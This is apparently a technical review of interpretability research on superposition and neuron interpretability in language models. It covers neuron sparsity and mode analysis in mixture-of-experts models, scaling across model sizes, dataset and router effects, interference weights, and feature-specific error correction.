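Cammarata also tried to force a network into superposition by cutting a layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining from scratch. 高 reports that all ten neurons remained interpretable but detected a broader range of features. For example, one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. This is weaker evidence against superposition than it may seem, because only sparse features shared dimensions in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues. Curves occur in almost every photo, so those models wouldn't predict much superposition in this layer either.

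### Removing the weakest activations

In November, Goodfire followed the essay with a more technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, instead of one large MLP, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also has a shared expert that processes every token.

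They first tested how many neurons the model needs at a time. For each token, they kept the most strongly activated neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%. If the loss was 2 before, it rose by 0.058, which lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct next token by slightly less than 6%. A different set of neurons is strongly activated on each token, so the result doesn't mean that 92.2% of the neurons are unnecessary.

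Tigges and colleagues then asked how many functions each neuron has. They traced which earlier neurons drive its activation and which later neurons use its output, and grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. A method that groups cases too loosely would find few modes in any direction, so a small number of modes is evidence about neurons only if arbitrary directions have more. The analysis therefore included random directions as baselines.

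Finally, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which Tigges and colleagues tested in three ways:

- Detection: given the description, a language model judged whether a passage would activate the neuron. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- Simulation: a model predicted the neuron's activation token by token where the neuron is strongly active. Using these predictions in place of the real activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.
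- Synthesis: a model used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Detection is the easiest of these tests. The description "sport" would usually be enough to distinguish a passage that activates a baseball neuron from random text, even though it misses most of what the neuron does. Sparse autoencoders trained on Heap and colleagues' random networks also received good explanation scores, which is another reason for caution. Simulation is more demanding because it uses the description to predict when and how strongly the neuron activates, and these predictions must be accurate enough for the rest of the model to use.

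Tigges and colleagues found that descriptions are most precise for the strongest activations, roughly those above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, which are also the most important to the model. They say that some neurons really are polysemantic.

In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, and they used neurons to trace circuits. If this holds, sparsity is no longer a reason to prefer sparse autoencoder features to neurons.

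### Larger models need more neurons

The 92.2% comes from a single model. To see whether the result depends on model size, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning they have one MLP per layer and no router. The study measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%.

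In all four families of dense models, the share of neurons needed fell as model size increased. In Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model has about 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold.

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
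| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Even the smallest share among the Gemma models is well above the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept. Part of the difference is that they left the shared expert untouched and did not count it. Including it raises the share in their model to about 18%, inneratom-ai calculates. If all of the neurons are ranked together, the model needs 12%.

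Whether the share or the number matters depends on what we want to explain. A falling share means larger models use their neurons more selectively. But a complete account of how the largest Gemma model predicts one token would have to cover about 286,000 neurons, even if each had a perfect description. An account of one behaviour, such as how the model completes a particular fact, may need far fewer.

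On Cammarata's account, we would expect this increase, because one neuron for cars becomes many neurons for specific kinds of car when a network has more room. The increase is therefore not evidence that individual neurons have become less clear. The limit on the rise in loss also becomes stricter with size, because larger models usually have a lower loss. A 2.9% rise is 0.087 for a model with a loss of 3, but 0.058 for one with a loss of 2. The study doesn't test the estimate that 90% of poles have one main job, but inneratom-ai plans to test it next.

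### What the router and the dataset contribute

A neuron can look selective because it receives a narrow set of inputs. If a router sends only numbers to one expert, every neuron in that expert will activate most strongly on numbers, even if its weights are random.

inneratom-ai found signs of this in two mixture-of-experts models. The strongest activations of an expert's neurons fell on few distinct tokens, but only among the tokens that the router sent to that expert. When the study grouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard method for sorting similar vectors into groups, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent clarity in these models therefore comes from the sorting. This may not apply to the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is, and inneratom-ai has not yet run the check there.

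The choice of texts raises a similar problem for every model. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that has a rare second mode for tornadoes. In a dataset without weather reports, it would appear to have only one. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts the Goodfire results come from and proposes harder ones:

- patterns that the model can learn only from the prompt
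- random words strung together
- strange tokens that are known to disrupt models
- system prompts and other texts that training has given special weight
- jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training

The argument is that people want interpretability mainly for unexpected behaviour, so a description has to work on unfamiliar inputs to be useful. The synthesis test checks this to a small extent, because its texts are new. But it only tests whether inputs that fit the description activate the neuron. It doesn't look for inputs that activate the neuron without fitting the description, which would reveal a second function.

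### One effect, several causes

All of this work studies, at least in part, what activates a neuron. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) focuses on what a neuron adds to the residual stream. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and text about the author of the fourth Gospel. These subjects have almost nothing in common, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. An automated description of the texts that activate it doesn't mention John.

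A researcher who studies only the preceding text would call this neuron polysemantic, but one who also looks at the next word could describe its cause as "the next word is John", much as Cammarata did with "boat". So whether a neuron has one cause depends partly on which descriptions we allow.

Shone and Dunlap measured how often neurons output a mix of concepts, using a method called the J-lens to interpret the neurons' output vectors. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. Some consistency is inevitable because a neuron can only add multiples of one vector. But the architecture does not require that vector to stand for one concept, so the low percentage is still informative.

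They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Earlier researchers had worried that each layer might use its own coordinates, which would make it hard to relate neurons in different layers.

Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Most of these neurons represent concepts related to the fact, so a person can still follow how the model recalls it. But the need to change so many is further evidence that a feature can lack a neuron of its own, even when the neurons involved are easy to interpret.

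Practical tests show the same pattern. In Part 2, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons, without any training, to detect harmful text. These neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar texts, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons' output vectors, used as steering vectors, worked about as well as trained methods.

### Why clean neurons don't settle the question of superposition

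These studies measure three properties that are easy to confuse: whether a neuron is active on few inputs, whether one description covers the texts that activate it, and whether it has one effect on the output. For each property, the table gives a simplified example of a neuron that lacks it but has the other two, so having any two does not guarantee the third.

| Neuron | Rarely active | One cause in the preceding text | One effect |
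|---|---|---|---|
| Active on nearly all English text; makes English words more likely | No | Yes | Yes |
| Active only for the password cracker and the Gospel; adds "John" | Yes | No | Yes |
| Active only on chess openings; makes "pawn" and "Tuesday" more likely | Yes | Yes | No |

None of these properties rules out superposition. We would expect sparse activity in a network that uses superposition. The best example so far of computation in superposition is the network that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained with fourth powers. Each of its 50 neurons helps compute 10 to 12 functions, but each input feature is positive only 1% of the time, so a neuron is strongly active on only about a tenth of inputs.

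A group of neurons can also represent more features than it has neurons when each neuron has one describable cause. For example, three neurons that detect "large", "striped" and "domestic" can distinguish a tiger, a horse, a tabby cat and an elephant if a text mentions one animal at a time. That makes four features in three dimensions. Cammarata would call this composition, and it is superposition only if "tiger" counts as a feature in its own right. The answer depends on what one counts as a feature, as it does for Smith's coloured shapes.

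Counting poles instead of neurons can also hide the fact that a neuron represents two unrelated features. Suppose a neuron's positive pole responds only to recipes and its negative pole only to court rulings. The neuron would score perfectly in an audit of poles because each pole responds to one feature, but it holds two unrelated features in one dimension. Elhage and colleagues often found such opposite pairs in their toy models. The poles of the V-shape neuron are less of a problem, because "pointed" and "round" could be two ends of one feature. To tell how common each case is, an audit would have to report how the two poles of each neuron are related.

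The absence of these properties does not prove superposition either, because neurons can be polysemantic in a layer with no more features than neurons. Superposition may be present in one part of a model and absent from another. If each of a layer's 4,000 neurons adds a different concept to a residual stream with 1,000 dimensions, the stream receives four times as many concepts as it has dimensions, even if every neuron has a single clear meaning. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects this kind of compression in the residual stream but not among the neurons, where it would cause too much noise.

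Two neurons in different layers can be strongly connected because the output vector of one overlaps with the input weights of the other, even if the two are never active together. Turner and colleagues call such connections interference weights when they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. They warn that these can make a computation hard to read from the weights even if every component has a clear meaning.

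## Do the toy-model results hold in large language models?

Researchers can't directly repeat the toy experiments in a language model, because they don't know its features, how often each one is active, or how much an error in each one raises the loss. Each test must use something observable in place of the true features.

| Prediction from toy models | What stands in for the true features |
|---|---|
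| Overlaps between vectors shrink as a layer gets wider | The tokens in the vocabulary |
| Unrelated features are spread apart, and related ones align | Scales from a survey, such as beautiful–ugly |
| Some weights do nothing but interfere | Tokens, and the entries of a learned dictionary |
| Networks suppress interference | Average differences between matched prompts |
| Layers compute more functions than they have neurons | Single neurons and pieces of the weights |

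A successful test does not establish that superposition caused the result, because some of these predictions also hold for random vectors or for networks with enough dimensions to represent their features without superposition.

### Width, overlap and scaling laws

A language model's loss falls roughly as a power of the model's size. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) propose in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that superposition is an important reason for this.

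A later version of the toy model of Elhage and colleagues differs from the original in two ways. Each feature i is active with its own probability pᵢ, and some features are much more common than others. Training also includes an extra term that controls the lengths of the feature vectors. If this term is ordinary weight decay, the network stores only the most frequent features, roughly one per dimension, but if it pulls every length towards 1, the network stores all the features.

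A network that stores only the d most frequent features has a loss of

(4/3) Σᵢ>d pᵢ

where 4/3 is the mean square of an active feature's value. How fast this falls depends on the data. If pᵢ is proportional to 1/i^1.2 and the list of features is very long, the loss is proportional to 1/d^0.2, so doubling the width lowers it by only about 13%.

If a network stores every feature, its loss comes from interference and grows with the squared overlaps between the feature vectors. These squared overlaps are about 1/d on average, where d is the network's width, so doubling the width halves the loss. In networks with 10,240 features, the fitted exponents for how loss falls with width were 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89 for three very different distributions of feature frequencies. The exponent rises clearly above 1 only if the frequencies fall more steeply than about 1/i^1.5, where i is a feature's rank by frequency.

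For language models, Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature, represented by the vector with which the model scores that token. They examined the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia families, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The mean squared cosine similarity between token vectors fell roughly as 1/d, though the data were noisy and they didn't fit a line. They then fitted the models' losses on four collections of text with

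L = C/dᵃ + L₀

L₀ is a separate constant for each model family and collection. It covers the loss that extra width can't reduce, such as loss from the unpredictability of language. The fit gave a = 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. The value inferred from published results for the Chinchilla models was 0.88 ± 0.06.

The overlaps are weak evidence about training. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can't fit into a few thousand dimensions without overlap, so the tokens are in superposition even in an untrained model. Borobia and colleagues showed that random vectors also have a mean squared overlap of about 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions.

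The exponent for the loss is more informative, but wider models are usually deeper too. In the Chinchilla models, parameter count grew as about d^2.5. Liu and colleagues expect part of the loss to come from processing in the layers, but they don't know how that part falls with depth. They also cite a theory in which the loss falls as 1/d because many parts of a network do the same task with independent errors, which average out. This theory doesn't require superposition, but it applies mainly to networks with more parameters than they need.

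Training models that differ only in width would remove the effect of depth. To test superposition itself, researchers would have to vary it at a fixed width, as in the toy model. Liu and colleagues point to nGPT, an architecture that fixes its weight vectors at length 1 and learns faster. But nGPT also fixes the length of its activation vectors, so the faster learning may have another cause.

Their measure of superposition can also miss some cases, because it counts a feature as stored only if its vector is longer than ½. If a network projects 10,000 correlated features onto 200 dimensions, the average squared length is 0.02, which corresponds to a length of about 0.14. The measure would count most of these features as missing, even if a linear probe could recover them.

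### Related and unrelated features

In toy models with independent features, interference is only noise, so training spreads the vectors apart. The toy network trained on words from Wikipedia instead gave similar vectors to words on the same topic. If language models behave like that network, the angle between two features' vectors should depend on how closely the features are related.

Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, compared such angles with human judgements from a survey in which 1,750 people in the US rated 360 words on scales such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly. For each of 32 scales, Kozlowski and Boutyline chose ten pairs of antonyms, computed the difference between the model's activation vectors for the two words in each pair, and averaged the ten differences to get what they call a semantic axis.

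In Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 70B, a word's position along an axis correlated with its human rating. The correlation was more than 0.8 for the best scales and more than 0.3 for the worst. The cosine similarity between two axes closely tracked the correlation between people's ratings on the two scales. Three principal components explained more than 45% of the variance among the axes in the smaller model and more than 33% in the larger one. If the axes were perpendicular and equally long, three components would explain 9.4%.

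These angles matter for steering. Kozlowski and Boutyline added one axis to the activations at the word being rated and asked the model about a different scale. For example, they could push "piano" towards "beautiful" and ask whether the model associated it more with "soft" or "hard". The more similar the two axes were, the more the answer shifted. The shifts were much smaller in the 70B model, but so were the effects on the steered scale.

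So the toy models with correlated features describe language models better than those with independent features. But the result doesn't require superposition, because even the smaller model has 3,072 dimensions, more than enough for 32 perpendicular axes. Near-perpendicular axes for unrelated scales wouldn't be evidence of superposition either, because random vectors in that many dimensions would also be nearly perpendicular.

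The axes may also align because each one mixes several features. Suppose a model represents beauty, softness and goodness along perpendicular vectors of length 1. If beautiful things and soft things in the chosen word pairs also tend to be good, the two axes might be

a_beauty + a_good and a_soft + a_good

These two directions have a cosine similarity of ½, and steering along either one would also make the word seem better. Researchers could check for this by building the beauty axis from texts that differ in beauty but are equally positive.

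### Weights that only interfere

Superposition should also produce interference weights, which are useless or harmful connections between components whose vectors happen to overlap. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied these connections in a small artificial network and found that a connection's effect on the loss predicted whether it belonged to the computation the network was meant to learn.

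In August 2026, Turner and colleagues looked for interference weights in a one-layer transformer trained on ordinary text and code. The model has 256 dimensions, 1,024 neurons, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and about 2.9 million parameters. To get more interpretable units than neurons, they replaced the MLP with a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts the MLP's output from its input. They calculated the "virtual weight" for each connection between tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs. For the direct path, this is the inner product of an input token's vector with an output token's vector. The model has about 331 million virtual weights.

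In one example, the model has to complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after the token "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" on the direct path favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse.

Turner and colleagues gave weights two scores. Effectiveness estimates how much the output probabilities change if the weight is removed. For a weight w to the score of a single output token, it is

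½ w² E[s² p(1 − p)]

where s is the activation at the start of the connection, p is the probability of that token, and E is the average over about 537 million tokens of text. A large weight therefore has little effect if its target is never plausible. For the same s, a weight to a token with a probability of 0.0001 must be 40 times as large as a weight to a token with a probability of 0.2 to be equally effective. The effectiveness of "IN" to "utions" was about a thousandth of that of the best weights from "IN".

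A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when that weight is removed, so harmful weights have negative helpfulness. Helpfulness takes much more computation to measure, so the estimates cover a random sample of 7,765 weights.

- 47.6% of the sampled weights were helpful on average, 12.7% had no effect, and the remaining 40% or so were harmful. Many of these effects were too small to distinguish from zero.
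- The helpful effects added up to about 13 times as much as the harmful ones.
- The most effective weights were all helpful. In every group of connections, the best of them had at least ten times the effectiveness of any harmful weight.

Removing the least effective 70% of all virtual weights raised the loss by 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But this still leaves about 50 million weights to explain, even though the model is tiny. A virtual weight's size was a much poorer guide than its effectiveness to whether it could be removed.

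For the direct path, there is a strong argument that superposition is the cause. The model has 16.8 million direct weights between pairs of tokens but calculates them all from about 2.1 million numbers, so training can't set each weight separately. Turner and colleagues see no reason why the weight to "utions" would be large if training could set it separately.

Incomplete training may contribute, since the loss was still falling when training ended. The training signal is also weak for a weight to an implausible token, because it is proportional to p. Harmful weights could therefore last a long time even in a model with room for every token.

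Turner and colleagues note that earlier researchers removed about 90% of the parameters of image models without hurting accuracy. This is weaker evidence of superposition, because a network might have spare parameters for other reasons.

The same caution applies to an earlier observation about Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model. Many of its virtual weights connected features that were never active together in millions of tokens. Anthropic's researchers suggested that these were interference weights, but had no further evidence. Any two features whose vectors aren't exactly perpendicular have an interference weight between them, whether or not the layer has more features than dimensions. Helpfulness would be a better test, but it takes too much computation for a model of that size.

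### Suppressing interference

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) argue that a network that computes in superposition must keep removing interference so that errors don't build up from layer to layer. It should therefore suppress small readings on many features at once while preserving a large reading on one. With a threshold of 1, for example, a change of length 1.2 along one feature gets through. If a change of the same length is split evenly between two perpendicular features, each reading is about 0.85 and neither gets through.

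In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) looked for this pattern in six language models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They rotated the activation vector at layer 2 towards a chosen direction, without changing its length, and measured how far the activations at the second-to-last layer moved. Small rotations had little effect, which is known as an activation plateau. They recorded the angle at which the effect passed a threshold, first for two directions separately and then for mixtures of the two.

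Let x and y be the two parts of the change at the edge of the plateau, each divided by the amount needed along that direction alone. The researchers fitted

xᵖ + yᵖ = 1

If p = 2, the edge of the plateau is an ellipse, and the two directions are no more special than their mixtures. This kind of response can single out at most d perpendicular directions, which is fewer than superposition requires. If p is above 2, a change that mixes the two directions must be larger than a change along one of them to have the same effect.

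Their main candidates for features were average differences between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". For these directions, p was about 2.3 across the six models, and it was 2.40 for the wealth and gender directions in Gemma-2-9B. For directions from a sparse autoencoder, and for directions found by searching for the ones the model is most sensitive to, p was lower but still above 2. For random directions and principal components, p was about 2. In a toy model with known features, p was above 2 along the true features and fell towards 2 as the researchers rotated the directions away from them.

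The effect is consistent but small. For two equally sensitive directions, an even mixture has to be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as a change along one of them to produce the same response. With p = 2.3, that is only about 5% larger. If the model responded only to the larger part, the mixture would have to be 41% larger.

A value above 2 also doesn't show that the layer has more features than dimensions. The threshold example also works in a network that has room for all its features, as long as its neurons respond to single features and ignore weak signals. To test for superposition more directly, researchers would have to find more than d directions that all pass, and these experiments covered far fewer.

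A later result makes it harder to know what the test detects. Ferreira da Silva applied it to 100 pairs of J-lens directions for Chinese words in Qwen3.6-27B. Shone and Dunlap had used the J-lens to interpret the outputs of neurons. The J-lens directions failed the test, while differences between matched prompts passed. Since the J-lens seems to work well otherwise, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim became less confident in both the test and the J-lens.

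### Are the neurons compressed too?

None of these four tests shows that a layer computes more functions than it has neurons. Linsefors argued in November 2026 that typical transformers don't do this, although they do compress features in the residual stream. The claim applies to well-trained models that are close to full capacity, because a model with room to spare doesn't need to compress anything. Linsefors gives four reasons:

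- Superposition everywhere would cause too much noise.
- The residual stream has a much greater need for compression.
- Correcting the errors would probably cost more than it gains.
- A method for splitting up a model's weights found fewer active parts in the MLPs than there are neurons.

The deeper the model, the more the residual stream has to compress. In a model with 32 layers and four times as many neurons per layer as residual stream dimensions, 128 neurons write to the stream for every dimension. There isn't the same need for compression among the neurons in one layer.

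Whether the noise raises the loss too much depends on how training penalises errors. The toy network with 50 neurons and 100 functions shared its neurons when training used fourth powers of the errors, but not when it used squares. A language model's loss grows with the square of a small error in a token's score, and at most in proportion to a large one. This is closer to squared errors than to fourth powers, which supports Linsefors's view.

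But an error in an early MLP passes through many layers before it affects any token's score. The activation plateaus suggest that small errors mostly have little effect on these layers' outputs, while large errors change them more. The penalty for an error in the early MLP may then grow more like the fourth power of the error's size, which would favour sharing.

The plateaus also suggest that models correct errors. This is compatible with Linsefors's view, because a neuron that reads from a compressed residual stream must ignore interference even if it computes only one function. The experiments don't show whether the correction only removes this interference or also allows neurons to share functions.

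The count of active parts comes from adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, by Bushnaq, Braun, Linsefors and colleagues, uses this method to split a model's weights into simple subcomponents, with the requirement that only a small fraction of them account for the model's behaviour on any given input. The number of subcomponents is only an indirect measure of the number of functions, since the method might merge functions or miss rare ones. Researchers could test the method on the 50-neuron network trained on fourth powers, where it should find about 100 functions.

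Measurements of neurons in large models give Linsefors some support. Tigges and colleagues found that one mode usually dominates a neuron in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, whereas a typical neuron should have many unrelated modes if the model shared its neurons the way that toy network does. They also found that few neurons matter on each token, which doesn't fit well with Newgas's network, in which every neuron contributes to every output. These comparisons count against those two mechanisms, but not against every way of computing in superposition.

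A model without superposition among its neurons must still be able to store more facts than it has neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that a fact depends on many neurons for related concepts, which suggests how. A model might use neurons for jazz, brass instruments and musicians to recall that Miles Davis played the trumpet, and use the same neurons to recall other facts. This is computation in superposition if each fact counts as a separate function, but not if only the concepts count.

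### Between toy models and large ones

The transformer studied by Turner and colleagues is a useful intermediate case. It learned from real text, but the units on its direct path are known exactly because both ends are tokens. The "utions" example therefore doesn't depend on whether a dictionary has found the right features. However, the model has only one layer, so it can't be used to study how later layers correct the errors of earlier ones.

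Researchers could extend this approach by changing one property at a time, for example by training otherwise identical small transformers on the same text with widths from 128 to 4,096. If a lack of dimensions causes the harmful weights, they should weaken as the model gets wider. If incomplete training causes them, longer training should help more than extra width. In models with several layers, researchers could also measure whether p moves closer to 2 as width increases, since wider models have less interference to suppress.

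Games are another intermediate case because the true state of the board is known. Researchers could run the perturbation test along the directions for "mine" and "yours" in an Othello network wide enough to represent the whole board without overlap. If p were above 2 there as well, a value above 2 in a language model would not be evidence of superposition.
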